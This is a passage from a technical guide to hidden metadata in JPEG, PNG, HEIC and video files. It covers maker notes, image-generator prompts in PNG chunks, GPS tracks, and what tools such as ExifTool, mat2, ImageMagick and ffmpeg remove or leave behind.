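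Each extra segment starts with a different identifying string from the main segment's, followed by a 32-character code, the total length of the extended XMP, and the position of this piece within it. The main XMP repeats the code in a field called HasExtendedXMP, so that software can match the pieces to it. If a simple tool deletes only the main segment, software that follows the rules finds no matching code and ignores the remaining pieces. The file then appears to have no XMP, although it still contains two segments of sound.

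### What maker notes contain

Camera manufacturers use the maker note for data that the EXIF standard doesn't cover. Much of it concerns focus, exposure and colour, but ExifTool's tables also include values that identify a camera, its owner or a group of pictures:

| Manufacturer | Tags | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | BurstUUID, ContentIdentifier, PhotoIdentifier | which files belong together |
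| Apple | PhotosAppFeatureFlags, CameraType | whether the phone detected a person or pet; whether it used the front camera |
| Canon | OwnerName, SerialNumber, FileNumber | whose camera it was, which one, and roughly where the picture falls in its sequence |
| Nikon | SerialNumber, ShutterCount, LocationInfo | which camera, how many pictures it had taken, and a place |

The iPhone entries come from ExifTool's *Apple Tags*. BurstUUID is the same for all pictures in a burst, so two strangers who each receive one could establish that the same phone took both pictures within seconds of each other. The table also has several tags with names like "Apple_0x004e", which means ExifTool's developers know the tags exist but not what they are for.

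ExifTool's *Canon Tags*, in the old edition for version 7.30, already lists the owner's name and the camera's serial number. Many owners never enter their name in the camera, but the serial number is recorded without any action from them. It links an anonymous picture to every other picture from that camera, including any the owner has published under their own name, though it doesn't identify anyone by itself.

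On Nikon cameras, the shutter count also shows the order in which photographs were taken. If two photographs from the same model have counts of 41,207 and 41,212, they probably came from one camera, shortly after each other. ExifTool's *Nikon Tags* explains that Nikon also uses the count as a key to encrypt other parts of the maker note. When someone uses ExifTool to overwrite the count, it re-encrypts those parts with the new number, so they remain readable.

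### Why maker notes are hard to edit

Many maker notes look like a small EXIF directory, with entries and offsets, but manufacturers measure the offsets from different points. Even a single manufacturer may change formats. Exiv2, for example, distinguishes three Nikon formats and has to detect which one a camera used.

A maker note's pointers can become wrong when another program moves the note. For example, suppose a serial number in the note starts 1,200 bytes after the TIFF header, and the note's pointer to it is 1,200. If an editor deletes 340 bytes of text before the note, the serial number moves to byte 860 but the pointer stays at 1,200, so a metadata reader finds other bytes there or nothing useful. ExifTool may then warn of "Possibly incorrect maker notes offsets (fix by -340?)". Its `-F` option applies the correction and can make the serial number readable again, so the damage doesn't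 protect the serial number from someone willing to repair the note.

Deleting the camera's make and model can make the maker note unreadable to some programs, including ExifTool, which use these two tags to work out its format. The list of tags then gets much shorter, but the serial number is still in the file. The ExifTool FAQ advises anyone who deletes the make and model to delete the maker note as well, with `exiftool -make= -model= -makernotes:all= image.jpg`.

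ExifTool treats most maker-note tags as permanent, so a user can change their values but can't delete them individually. This is partly because the manufacturers' software may rely on them. ExifTool's documentation marks a few exceptions, and for numbers at fixed positions in a block it suggests writing a zero instead. To remove a permanent tag completely, the user normally has to delete the whole maker note.

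If ExifTool doesn't recognise a maker note, it copies the block unchanged when it edits the rest of the file. Deleting only the GPS data therefore leaves the block and everything in it in the new picture. The FAQ mentions a small risk that the copy will be corrupt if the note contains offsets from the start of the file, but the data is more likely to survive intact, which is worse for privacy.

dwlott (2022), in *Why are some groups not deletable?*, met such a block in photographs from a Pixel XL, a Google phone. ExifTool reported "Unrecognized MakerNotes", and the warning was still there after an attempt to delete the note. dwlott didn't post the command for that attempt, so it's unclear why it failed. The next attempt used the repair command that deletes the EXIF block and copies everything back, and a block that ExifTool copies back will of course trigger the same warning. Harvey looked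 at the data and found no recognisable structure. He wondered whether the phone had compressed it.

He may have been right. ExifTool can now read some of Google's maker notes, which its tables describe as encrypted and compressed. They include the phone's model, hardware revision and Android version, and the date of the picture. These notes are stored inside XMP, so they may not be the block that dwlott found. Commands that delete the EXIF data or its maker note leave them in place. An unreadable block isn't necessarily harmless, because a photograph published in 2022 stays in circulation and somebody may work out the format years later.

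### Deletion by name and deletion by block

The portrait of the witness kept its location because the command named only one group, and the location was also stored under other names elsewhere. Listing more names would help, but the list would have to be very long. One copy of ExifTool's documentation gives a total of 27,474 tags, and a later copy gives 27,985, so someone who had reviewed every tag in the first copy would have at least 511 new ones to review.

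Deleting whole metadata blocks doesn't require a list of tags to remove. Deleting the EXIF block removes the serial number and the undecoded Apple tags, and deleting the XMP and IPTC blocks removes the street name, the edit history and the face data.

ExifTool's `-all:all=` command deletes entire metadata blocks. According to ExifTool's documentation, `-2all:all=` deletes tags individually instead. Most maker-note tags are permanent, meaning ExifTool can't delete them individually, so the second command should leave them behind. Similarly, `-time:all=` removes the dates that ExifTool can delete individually, but not a date inside a maker note.

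Block deletion can also fail if a tool doesn't recognise the block's boundaries. StarGeek recalled a few files from websites with XMP so malformed that `-XMP:all=` couldn't clear it, so he had to delete all the metadata. He described such files as very rare.

The newspaper can still keep the photographer's credit by using `-all= -tagsfromfile @ -artist`, a pattern from ExifTool's documentation. The editor now has to name each tag to keep, so forgetting one loses a caption or copyright line but doesn't reveal an address. Copying back a whole group such as `-xmp:all` would undo this protection, because it would restore the XMP coordinates. The editor also needs to read any caption before restoring it, since a phrase like "outside her home in Mill Lane" would reveal the location.

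## Text chunks in PNG files

Most images an agent makes itself, such as screenshots, charts and pictures from image generators, are PNGs. These files seldom contain GPS coordinates, but they can contain text chunks that ordinary viewers don't display. Some image generators store the user's whole prompt in them.

Adler, Boutell and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*, define a PNG as an eight-byte signature followed by a series of chunks. Each chunk has four parts. The following one names Ana Ruiz as the picture's author:

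| Part | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 bytes | 00 00 00 0F (15 bytes of data) |
| Type | 4 bytes | 74 45 58 74 (the letters "tEXt") |
| Data | 15 bytes | "Author", a zero byte, "Ana Ruiz" |
| Checksum | 4 bytes | a number calculated from the type and the data |

A program removes the name by leaving out all 27 bytes of the chunk when it writes the new file. This is much easier than editing EXIF, because other chunks normally contain no offsets that need correcting. If the program only overwrote the name with spaces, it would also have to recalculate the checksum, or other software might treat the file as damaged.

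### What the letters in a chunk's name mean

The case of each letter in a chunk's type tells software how to treat a chunk it doesn't recognise:

| Letter | Uppercase | Lowercase | In tEXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | critical: needed to show the picture | ancillary: a viewer can ignore it | t, ancillary |
| second | public: the W3C, the web standards body, defines it | private: any company can define it | E, public |
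| third | normal | reserved for future versions | X, normal |
| fourth | unsafe to copy after changes to the picture | safe to copy | t, safe |

"Safe" here means only that the chunk doesn't depend on the picture data. Suppose a PNG shows two people and has a tEXt chunk with the description "Ana and Ben outside the clinic". Someone crops Ben out with an editor that doesn't recognize tEXt. Cropping changes the width in IHDR, the header chunk, and the compressed picture in IDAT, both critical chunks. The editor must then drop any unknown chunk whose last letter is uppercase, but it may copy tEXt, which would leave Ben's name in the file.

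Adler and colleagues require a conforming "PNG editor" to preserve unknown chunks whenever the copying rules permit it. They use the term only for programs that modify an existing PNG, such as a utility that adds a caption. Ordinary image editors usually discard chunks they don't recognise when reading a picture, so the caption utility is riskier for privacy. It may copy even unknown chunks marked unsafe to copy, as long as it leaves the critical chunks alone.

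### Where text, XMP and EXIF go

PNG has three kinds of text chunk and, since the third edition, an official chunk for EXIF:

| Chunk | Contents | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| tEXt | a keyword and text in Western European characters | none |
| zTXt | the same | always |
| iTXt | a keyword and text in any language | optional |
| eXIf | an EXIF block | none |

The PNG specification suggests keywords such as Author, Creation Time, Software and Source (the device used to create the image). Programs can invent others, and a file can have several text chunks with the same keyword, so deleting the first "Comment" may leave a second. Searching the file's raw bytes for "Ruiz" will find the name in a tEXt chunk but not in a zTXt chunk, because zTXt text is compressed.

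PNG files store XMP, which can hold coordinates, edit history and face names, in an iTXt text chunk with the keyword `XML:com.adobe.xmp`. Text chunks may come before or after the picture data, but according to ExifTool's *PNG Tags*, some Apple and Adobe programs don't read XMP that comes after it. A user who checks a file with one of these programs could wrongly conclude that it has no XMP. ExifTool 11.63 and later move existing text chunks in front of the picture data whenever they write a PNG, so the XMP may show up in those programs after an unrelated edit.

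The eXIf chunk holds the same block as a JPEG's EXIF segment, including the GPS directory and any thumbnail. heise online's *After more than twenty years* counts EXIF support among the three central additions in the 2025 edition. The chunk can be up to two gigabytes, so the 64-kilobyte limit that keeps JPEG thumbnails small doesn't apply. Adler and colleagues warn against assuming that an editor has updated the thumbnail.

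Before the eXIf chunk existed, programs had to put EXIF data somewhere else. Exiv2's *The Metadata in PNG files* explains that Exiv2 stored EXIF and IPTC data as text in zTXt chunks, which are compressed. A search for an eXIf chunk or for readable text will miss a GPS position stored this way.

The specification's privacy advice covers GPS coordinates in eXIf but not text chunks. It also describes how some programs have cropped PNGs by changing only the width and height in the header, which leaves the pixels outside the new edges in the file. Deleting the text chunks does not remove those pixels.

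### Prompts and workflows from image generators

ComfyUI is a program in which users generate images by connecting processing steps, called nodes, on a canvas. When it saves a PNG, it writes two tEXt chunks by default, as ComfyUI's *Workflow Metadata* explains. The `prompt` chunk contains the nodes and inputs that ComfyUI needed to make the picture, which normally include the written prompt. The `workflow` chunk contains the complete canvas with its layout. Anyone who receives the file can drag it into ComfyUI to restore the canvas. This helps people share techniques, but the canvas may also contain notes or abandoned prompts unrelated to the final image.

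Both chunks can contain file names. ComfyUI doesn't embed models or input pictures, and it warns that a recovered workflow may stop working if someone renames or moves them, so the workflow must refer to them by name. If a user starts from a photograph called `ana_ruiz_passport.jpg`, that name can end up in the generated picture's metadata. A full folder path, which often includes the user's account name, can also end up there if a node takes a path as input. Custom nodes can add other fields.

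Users can stop ComfyUI from embedding workflows in PNG files by starting it with `--disable-metadata` or by changing a setting in the desktop version. Files saved before the change still contain their workflows.

The other widely used program is Stable Diffusion web UI, which most people call AUTOMATIC1111 after its developer's pseudonym. It writes one text entry, `parameters`, containing the prompt, random seed, image size and other settings, and normally the model's name. The entry usually omits the model's folder, but names can still be revealing. People train small add-on models on photographs of one person and name the file after that person, and the prompt then has to mention that file. Extensions can add to the entry, as the sample code in *this is an extension for developers* shows.

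The setting that controls this entry, `enable_pnginfo`, is on by default, and for a time turning it off didn't always work. The function that saves images wrote the text to every PNG without checking the setting, so a user who had turned it off could have gone on publishing prompts. AUTOMATIC1111 added the check in *Merge pull request #10808 from AUTOMATIC1111/fix-disable-png-info*. Maier's code for the save button did check the setting, so testing only that button wouldn't have revealed the fault.

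The repaired function also writes any other text entries that the program passes to it with the image, so entries from an earlier picture can end up in the new one.

An agent that generates an illustration for a client may put the client's name, an unannounced product or its own instructions into the prompt. If the agent publishes the PNG unchanged, anyone can recover all of this with a metadata reader.

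### What screenshot tools add

Screenshot tools write much less. Recent versions of macOS typically add the comment "Screenshot" and embed the display's colour profile, whose name can identify the monitor. Microsoft's Snipping Tool generally adds only colour and resolution data. On Linux, the metadata depends on the desktop. GNOME's tool writes "gnome-screenshot" under the keyword Software and the date and time under Creation Time. The Python library Matplotlib similarly records its own name and version by default in the charts it saves as PNGs.

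Any update can change these details, so it is worth running `exiftool -a -G1 -s screenshot.png` on a test screenshot from the machine the agent uses. The creation time can reveal when someone took a screenshot, even if they renamed the file to hide this.

### What each remover deletes

Krawetz had expected ExifTool's `-all=` to delete every optional chunk, but it left some in place. Harvey replied in October 2024 that the command deletes all tEXt, zTXt and iTXt chunks. Deleting these removes prompts, workflows and XMP. The command keeps other optional chunks, such as those for transparency and colour, because they affect how the picture looks. It should also remove eXIf, which ExifTool treats as an ordinary EXIF block.

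ExifTool's `-all=` may leave three kinds of data in a PNG. A company's private chunk can survive if ExifTool doesn't recognise it, whereas in a JPEG `-all=` removes unknown APP segments. It is also unclear from Harvey's answer whether the command removes tIME, the chunk that records when the image was last changed. Adding `-PNG:ModifyDate=` targets it by name. ExifTool also keeps any data after the end chunk unless the command includes `-Trailer:All=`.

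Deleting a generator's text by name is less reliable than deleting all metadata with `-all=`. An ordinary ExifTool installation can't write ComfyUI's `workflow` tag by name. In *Copy the ComfyUI "Workflow" tag from png to another*, Koalakoker describes trying to copy the tag between files. ExifTool reported that it was "not defined" and left the second file unchanged. A command to delete only that tag would probably fail for the same reason, while `-all=` doesn't require the tag's name.

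According to ImageMagick's *command line options*, `-strip` removes profiles, comments, EXIF, dates and all three kinds of text chunk. It also removes several chunks that ExifTool keeps to preserve the colours, including sRGB and cHRM, so the picture may look slightly different afterwards. It doesn't remove orNT, a chunk for the picture's orientation, unless the user also sets `-orient Undefined`.

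That list has changed over the years. In *Strip PNG:datemodify metadata?*, fotinakis reports that `-strip` used to remove a modification date but no longer did so in version 6.8.9. According to the April 2014 release notes, the option had stopped removing the background colour, resolution and some other data from PNGs. The current list includes the background colour again.

ImageMagick can also add dates when it writes a PNG. In *PNG writer stores creation date unconditionally?*, Wojciech used the option meant to exclude them, but the dates stayed. The developer found that the option failed because the code checked for "Date:" but the keyword was "date:", and PNG keywords are case-sensitive.

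mat2's full mode needs no such list, because it redraws the picture.

### Why a check for EXIF is not enough

A metadata checker written for phone photographs typically looks for an EXIF block or a GPS tag. A PNG from ComfyUI normally has neither, so it passes the check even though it contains the whole workflow. When ComfyUI saves an animated WebP, it stores the same data in EXIF tags, so the check for an EXIF block would detect it.

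Software libraries can lead to the same mistake. ImageSharp, an image library for Microsoft's .NET platform, has separate switches for EXIF data and text chunks, listed in Six Labors' *Enum PngChunkFilter* as `ExcludeExifChunk` and `ExcludeTextChunks`. A programmer who sets only the first will produce PNGs that lack eXIf but still contain their prompts, and possibly coordinates in XMP. A PNG checker has to read every text chunk, decompress it if necessary, and search the values even under keywords it doesn't recognize.

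### How a conversion added a server's files

Converting a PNG can also put private data into it. In 2022, researchers found that ImageMagick could copy the contents of an unrelated file on the same computer into the new image. In its entry on the flaw, *CVE-2022-44268*, the cloud security company Wiz traces it to the way ImageMagick handled text chunks. An attacker could upload a specially prepared PNG to a website that resized pictures, then download the result with the stolen data inside. The stolen file could be anything ImageMagick had permission to read, such as a configuration file with passwords.

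*CVE-2022-44268* (2023), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as medium (6.5 out of 10). The flaw hardly mattered for someone resizing their own photographs at home. An agent that accepts pictures from strangers, converts them and publishes the results is much more like the website in the example. Checking the incoming PNG for the server's passwords would have found nothing, because ImageMagick added them during the conversion.

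Updates fixed the flaw in early 2023. Checkmarx's *Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor* lists releases up to 7.1.0-51 as affected, and up to 6.9.12-66 in the older series. On Linux, the main version number can be misleading. Debian's *CVE-2022-44268* lists packages numbered 6.9.11.60 as fixed, because Debian added the repair to the old version instead of moving to a new one. An administrator has to compare the full package number, including the ending, with the distribution's list.

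## Location data in HEIC photos and video files

By default, iPhones save photos as HEIC files and videos as MOV files, while Android phones and action cameras normally record MP4. All three formats store their data in boxes, which Apple calls atoms. A box starts with a four-byte size and a four-letter type, followed by its contents. The size lets a program skip a box it can't read, as with JPEG segments. But a box can be far larger than the 64-kilobyte limit on JPEG segments, and it can contain other boxes.

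Bœsch (2017), an engineer at GoPro, wrote code that produces one of the simplest boxes. The code writes a zero where the size belongs, followed by the letters "gpmd" and twelve bytes of content, then replaces the zero with the actual size, 20 bytes.

An MP4 or MOV file has two large boxes. `mdat` holds the compressed pictures and sound, and `moov` describes them, including the dates, the list of tracks, and where each piece of a track begins in the file. The video in a motion photo's trailer is a complete MP4, so it has its own `moov`. A HEIC photo has no `moov` but has a `meta` box that indexes everything in the file.

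### Pictures and metadata as items in one index

HEIC treats the main picture, the thumbnail, the EXIF block and the XMP block all as numbered items. Their contents normally sit together in `mdat`, and five boxes inside `meta` describe them:

| Box | What it records |
|---|---|
| `pitm` | which item is the main picture |
| `iinf` | the number and type of every item |
| `iloc` | where each item's bytes start, and how many there are |
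| `iref` | how items relate, for example "thumbnail of" or "describes" |
| `iprp` | properties such as size, rotation, crop and colour profile |

strukturag's *libheif*, an open-source library for these files, supports thumbnails, depth maps, transparency and other auxiliary images, as well as several full pictures in one file. Docs.rs' *heic 0.1.5*, the documentation of another decoder, adds Apple's HDR gain map, a brightness map for high-contrast screens. A depth map or a gain map can show the outline of a person even if someone has painted over that person in the main picture.

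A JPEG's thumbnail is usually stored in the EXIF block, so deleting the block also removes the thumbnail. A HEIC thumbnail is a separate item, so it can remain after a program deletes the EXIF item. The same applies to any other auxiliary image.

Cropping is another risk because HEIC lets an editor record a crop as a property without changing the compressed picture. Viewers then show only the part inside the crop, but the rest is still in the file, and deleting the metadata doesn't remove it. Rotation is normally a property too, so a HEIC photo should stay upright after someone deletes its EXIF data.

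libheif's sample code for reading EXIF retrieves at most one metadata block, from one picture in the file. That is enough for a photo viewer, but a privacy checker based on the same code could miss a second EXIF block or one that belongs to another picture. `heif-info -d photo.heic` prints the file's full box structure, which shows any additional blocks.

### Why deleting an item is harder than dropping a segment

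To remove EXIF from a JPEG, a program leaves out one segment and copies the rest. In a HEIC file, it has to edit several lists that refer to each other. Suppose a photo has one EXIF item that describes the main picture. In a common layout, the item takes 21 bytes in `iinf`, 16 in `iloc` and 14 in `iref`. If a program removes all three entries, the `meta` box becomes 51 bytes shorter, and everything after it moves that much closer to the start of the file.

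The positions in `iloc` are usually measured from the start of the file, so each is now wrong by 51 bytes. The program has to correct them all, because one wrong position can make the picture unreadable. If it also cuts 2,000 bytes of EXIF data out of `mdat`, it has to correct the positions of items stored after the cut by another 2,000.

A phone photo has many positions to correct. In the ExifTool forum thread *HEIC format changes* (wywh, 2025), Harvey charts an iPhone 15 photo whose item numbers go past 65. iPhones typically divide a picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A 4,032 by 3,024 photo needs eight columns and six rows of tiles, so the main picture alone consists of 48 items.

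A program could avoid this work by deleting only the entries, but the EXIF bytes would then stay in `mdat`, just as the camera's name stayed in the JPEGs that Windows Explorer had supposedly cleaned.

### The colour profile that mat2 can't remove

The colour profile is even harder to delete because it is stored as a property in a shared list rather than as an item, and each item refers to its properties by their position in that list. A file can contain several profiles, each of which may be used by several items.

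When told to delete all metadata, ExifTool 13.17 and earlier also deleted the colour profile from HEIC photos, and wywh found that the photos no longer opened. Copying in a profile from another HEIC file used to repair them, but with iPhone photos from iOS 18.2 this could badly distort the colours. Harvey explained that these files contain several different profiles, and that ExifTool overwrote all of them with the same one.

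Since version 13.18, `exiftool -all=` keeps the ICC profile and prints the warning "Not deleting permanent ICC_Profile directory". Harvey announced that version 13.19 would also restrict writing to the main picture's profile. Users can still force the deletion by redefining the tag in a configuration file, but that is meant for testing.

This also limits mat2, which uses ExifTool for HEIC photos. In version 0.14.0, `mat2 photo.heic` ran the lightweight cleaning by default. The HEIC tags that this version treats as harmless include the picture's size and compression settings but nothing from a colour profile, so with a recent ExifTool, `mat2 --show` would still list the profile's tags after a successful cleaning.

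In *mat2 0.15.0*, Voisin made this limit explicit by requiring the `-L` option for HEIC photos. The profile reveals little, since an iPhone's usually indicates an Apple device and nothing about its owner. The change can still cause a leak if a script calls mat2 without `-L` and, because no cleaned copy exists, sends the original with its full metadata.

It is safer to convert the photo to JPEG or PNG and then clean the result with mat2's full mode. `heif-dec`, which comes with libheif, does the conversion. It converts every picture that the HEIC file stores as a separate image, so it may write several files. Users should look at all of them before uploading the folder.

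### Where a video stores a single position

A phone usually writes one position into a video, the place where the recording began. Depending on the phone and the format, it can be in any of these places:

| Place in the file | Typical source | Form |
|---|---|---|
| `©xyz` in `moov/udta` | Android phones | text |
| `loci` in `moov/udta` | older phones; ffmpeg | binary numbers and a place name |
| `com.apple.quicktime.location.ISO6709` in `moov/meta` | iPhones | text |
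| embedded XML | Sony cameras | XML text |

The text follows ISO 6709, an international standard for writing coordinates. Here is a complete `©xyz` box for a video that someone started recording at the Eiffel Tower:

| Part | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 00 00 00 1E | 30 bytes in all |
| Type | A9 78 79 7A | `©xyz` |
| Text length | 00 12 | 18 characters |
| Language | 15 C7 | English |
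| Text | 18 bytes | `+48.8584+002.2945/` |

The first plus sign means north and the second means east; a minus sign would mean south or west. Two digits before the decimal point in the latitude and three in the longitude indicate decimal degrees, while four and five would indicate degrees and minutes. Apple usually puts the altitude in metres before the slash that ends the string.

One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so a step in the fourth decimal place is about 11 metres from north to south. The same step from east to west is about 7 metres at this latitude, because meridians converge towards the poles. If the phone rounds to the nearest step, the position in the string is within 7 metres of the one the phone calculated. GPS is often off by a few metres, and by more between tall buildings. This accuracy is normally enough to identify the address of a detached house.

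The `loci` box comes from 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile phones. It stores coordinates in binary, in steps of 1/65,536 of a degree (about 1.7 metres from north to south), so a search for text such as "+48.85" won't find them.

Converting a video can move its location data from one box to another. ffmpeg is a free program that reads, copies and converts most video formats. *avformat/movenc* (Niedermayer, 2015) made it write the `©xyz` box in MOV files, and *movenc* (Storsjö, 2016) added the `loci` box for 3GP and MP4. A checker that looks only for `©xyz` could find the location in an original MOV and miss it in a converted MP4.

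Converting a video sometimes removes its location. FFmpeg's bug report *GPS coordinates location and other iOS metadata in MOV are not copied* describes an iPhone video that lost its location when converted to MP4. In *GPS coordinates getting lost after encoding*, timvw restored the lost coordinates by using another program to copy the entire `moov/meta` box from the original. In *ffmpeg don't copy the metadata of my file*, Fractale reported that version 6.0 dropped a Panasonic camera's model name even though Fractale had told it to copy the metadata. Such gaps are an unreliable way to remove metadata, because developers treat them as bugs and may fix them.

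Sony's XML stores coordinates outside the standard location fields. *Sony Alpha Video Metadata* offers a script that copies them into fields that photo services such as Google Photos can read. A separate file beside the video usually contains the same XML, and cleaning the video doesn't affect that file.

### Tracks that record a whole route

An action camera can store its position throughout a recording. Trek View, which publishes guides to 360-degree photography, explains that cameras put this data in a separate track alongside the video and sound tracks, rather than in each frame. The tracks use the same clock, so a program can match a position to each moment of the video.

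GoPro's track, which has the type `gpmd`, contains GPS positions and readings from the camera's motion sensors. Many GoPro models record about 18 positions a second, so a ten-minute bicycle ride produces some 10,800. If the recording began at home, the track in an uncut copy still starts there, even if the owner removes the `©xyz` box and publishes only the scenic part of the ride.

Google engineers worked on FFmpeg support for another such track, which holds GPS, acceleration and camera orientation data, in *This change adds an encoder for Camera metadata motion*. Drones often write positions as subtitles, either in the video or in a separate file. Dashcams vary most. Some use a subtitle track, others put blocks of GPS data in their own format between the frames, and many also print the speed and coordinates on the picture.

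`exiftool -ee -G3 video.mp4` reads the telemetry tracks that record a video's route. The `-ee` option makes ExifTool extract embedded data, and without it the list of tags doesn't show the route. ExifTool can read many telemetry formats this way but can't delete the tracks.

### mat2's ffmpeg command, option by option

mat2 cleans videos by remuxing them with ffmpeg. The command in Debian's *video.py*, the video code of mat2 0.14.0, contains the following options:

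| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `-i video.mp4` | names the input |
| `-y` | overwrites an existing output file |
| `-map 0` | selects every track |
| `-codec copy` | copies the tracks without decoding them |
| `-loglevel panic`, `-hide_banner` | suppress ffmpeg's messages |
| `-map_metadata -1` | drops titles, locations and other descriptive fields |
| `-map_chapters -1` | drops chapter marks |
| `-disposition 0` | clears flags such as "default track" |
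| `-fflags +bitexact` | stops ffmpeg from adding its own name and version to the file |
| `-flags:v +bitexact`, `-flags:a +bitexact` | do the same for the video and audio encoders |

A comment in the code accurately describes the metadata that `-map_metadata -1` removes as "supperficial" (sic). The option removes the fields that describe the file and its tracks, but not the contents of a track, such as the GPS route in a `gpmd` track.

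Picture quality doesn't change, and phone videos should stay upright. According to FFmpeg's 8.1 manual, mirrored on GitVerse, a copied video keeps its rotation data if the output format supports it. In MP4 files, mat2 treats that data as harmless.

mat2 0.14.0 has code for three video formats, MP4, AVI and WMV. It has none for MOV, so it doesn't clean the videos that an iPhone normally records. The announcement of version 0.15.0 doesn't mention MOV either. A Live Photo from an iPhone consists of a HEIC photo and a short MOV file, so mat2 can clean only half of it.

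### What happens to the GPS track

`-map 0` selects every track, including the GPS track, so the outcome depends on what other tracks the file has. GoPro videos usually include a timecode track, `tmcd`, which film editors use to synchronise cameras. ffmpeg can read this track but rejects it when copying to an MP4.

importon, in *GoPro metadata not properly handled*, reported this in 2019 after trying to keep all the tracks of a GoPro video. ffmpeg stopped with the message "Could not find tag for codec none in stream #2". Other users later confirmed it for versions 4.4 and 6.1.1. Dernoncourt (2024), in *How can I extract the last few seconds of a GoPro video*, got the same error with a newer version.

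mat2's command should fail on such a file for the same reason. mat2 then reports a failure, but the user doesn't see ffmpeg's explanation because `-loglevel panic` hides it. No GPS data leaks at this point. It leaks if the user or the agent gives up on cleaning and uploads the original.

Without a timecode track, the copy succeeds. A 360-degree video that Trek View examined has three tracks, for video, sound and `gpmd` telemetry. The label on its video track, "Core Media Video", suggests that Apple software exported the file without removing the telemetry. ffmpeg accepts `gpmd` in an MP4 because Bœsch's patch added support for it in 2017. If mat2 processes this video, the cleaned copy should still contain the complete route.

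Dernoncourt's experiment supports this. He selected the video, sound and telemetry tracks of a GoPro file by name and copied them into a new MP4. The tracks' creation dates were gone from the listing, but the `gpmd` track was still there. He wanted to keep it, so he didn't use `-map_metadata -1`, and nobody seems to have published a test of mat2's exact command on such a file. The track very likely survives that command, but a user with a GoPro can check in a minute with `exiftool -ee`.

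The location data is too small to notice from the file's size. In Dernoncourt's file, the telemetry track took 59 kilobits per second and the video almost 60,000, so the route made up about a thousandth of the file.

The new file also had a timecode track, although Dernoncourt hadn't selected the old one. ffmpeg had apparently built the new track from a time stored in the video track's description. The timecode was 23:26:28, which looks like the time of day on the camera's clock.

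The remedy is to name the tracks to keep:

`ffmpeg -i in.mp4 -map 0:v:0 -map 0:a:0 -c copy -map_metadata -1 -map_chapters -1 -fflags +bitexact out.mp4`

This copies the first video track and the first audio track. It leaves out telemetry, timecode and subtitles, so it should also work on the GoPro files that stop mat2. If the video has no audio track, the user has to remove `-map 0:a:0`. The user could instead keep `-map 0` and add `-dn`, which FFmpeg's manual describes as skipping data tracks, but that would keep a drone's subtitles.

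Leaving out `-map` is safer than using `-map 0`. According to FFmpeg's guide to the option, without `-map` the program selects one track of each type instead of every track. The selection can still include a subtitle track.

The output format also matters, because users in importon's thread could copy all the tracks, including timecode and telemetry, into a MOV file without an error. An agent that gets around the MP4 error by changing the file extension to `.mov` produces a video that plays well but still contains the whole route.

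### When `-map_metadata -1` stopped working

For about a year, some versions of ffmpeg only partly carried out the `-map_metadata -1` option. In *Behavior of map_metadata -1 no longer strips metadata as expected*, migan10 (2023) reported on 28 January that the option removed the metadata for the whole file but left the metadata for individual tracks. In the example, an MKV video, the output still contained the name of the program that had made the file, MakeMKV 1.17.2, and the date and time it did so.

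The cause was a cleanup of ffmpeg's source code. In October 2022 the developer Anton Khirnov proposed removing ten lines that he said did the same thing as the block below them. Niedermayer (2022), in *fftools/ffmpeg_mux_init*, tested the change and found that `-map_metadata:s -1`, which names the tracks explicitly, now removed metadata that had previously survived. Khirnov replied that this fitted the documentation better. Their exchange didn't cover the shorter `-map_metadata -1`, which many scripts use.

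The repair took two attempts. Borgmann (2023) changed the code, also in *fftools/ffmpeg_mux_init*, so that the short option again applied to the file, its tracks and its chapters, and published the change on 25 March. But the change also stopped ffmpeg from automatically copying track metadata in some commands that were meant to keep it. Rheinhardt (2023) limited the effect to commands that switch copying off, and on 3 November the developers added his correction to the 6.0 and 6.1 series.

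The 6.0 series contained the faulty lines until that day, so the first release of version 6.0 has the problem. Later 6.0 updates and version 6.1 should not have it. On an affected version, migan10's workaround is to remove the metadata from the file and the tracks separately with `-map_metadata:g -1 -map_metadata:s -1`. This does no harm on other versions.

mat2 uses the short option, so its results depended on which ffmpeg the computer had. The damage was probably limited. migan10 had tested only MKV, which mat2's video code doesn't handle, and an MP4's position normally belongs to the file as a whole. But the GoPro timecode belongs to a track, so on version 6.0 even the command recommended above could leave the time of day in the video.

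### Dates that ExifTool can clear but not remove

ExifTool's `-all=` leaves a video's dates in place. *exiftool -all= does not remove dates* (Zetorg, 2024) describes one user's video that still had creation and modification dates for the movie, the track and the media after the command was run, all six set to 14 August 2010.

The dates remain because MP4 and MOV files store each one as a number at a fixed position in a required box, between other numbers that a player needs. An EXIF date, by contrast, is a directory entry that a program can delete. The video date counts the seconds since 1 January 1904, so midnight on 14 August 2010 is 3,364,588,800. Removing its four bytes would shift the numbers after it into the wrong places, so ExifTool can only overwrite the date with zero, which it then displays as `0000:00:00 00:00:00`.

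Zetorg's command for clearing a video's time tags is `exiftool -overwrite_original -time:all="" -wm w video.mp4`. The `-wm w` option lets ExifTool edit existing tags but not create new ones. Zetorg asked for a single option that would remove the tags it can and clear the rest, and StarGeek answered that there is none.

The movie has one pair of dates, and each track has two pairs. A file with one video track and one audio track therefore contains ten date fields, although Zetorg's list has only six names.

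mat2 gets the same result by remuxing, since ffmpeg writes zeros if it has no date to copy. Its code lists 17 fields with the values it expects in a clean MP4, including the six dates at zero, and it logs a warning that it has filled mandatory fields with standard data. A checker for outgoing videos should accept a zero date in the same way. If it flags every file that has a CreateDate, it will flag every MP4.

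StarGeek also warned Zetorg that ExifTool can't remove a GPS track because it doesn't edit a video's tracks. He recommended an ffmpeg command instead, but that command includes `-map 0`, so it would copy a `gpmd` track, as mat2's command does.

### What transcoding removes

Transcoding decodes a video's pictures and sound and compresses them again. For the video track, this is like re-encoding a photo, and it removes data that remuxing leaves in place. The common H.264 format lets a camera place messages between the compressed frames, and some camcorders use them to record the date, the exposure and even the position. Remuxing copies these messages along with the frames. migan10 noted that `-map_metadata -1` had never removed metadata inside the compressed stream. When ffmpeg transcodes the video, the new encoder normally receives only pixels, though ffmpeg may also pass on items such as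 closed captions and brightness data.

Transcoding a video doesn't remove the metadata stored outside the video track. By default, ffmpeg copies the file's general metadata, and it copies a track's metadata along with the track (Khirnov, 2010, *ffmpeg.c*). The command therefore still needs `-map_metadata -1` to strip the metadata.

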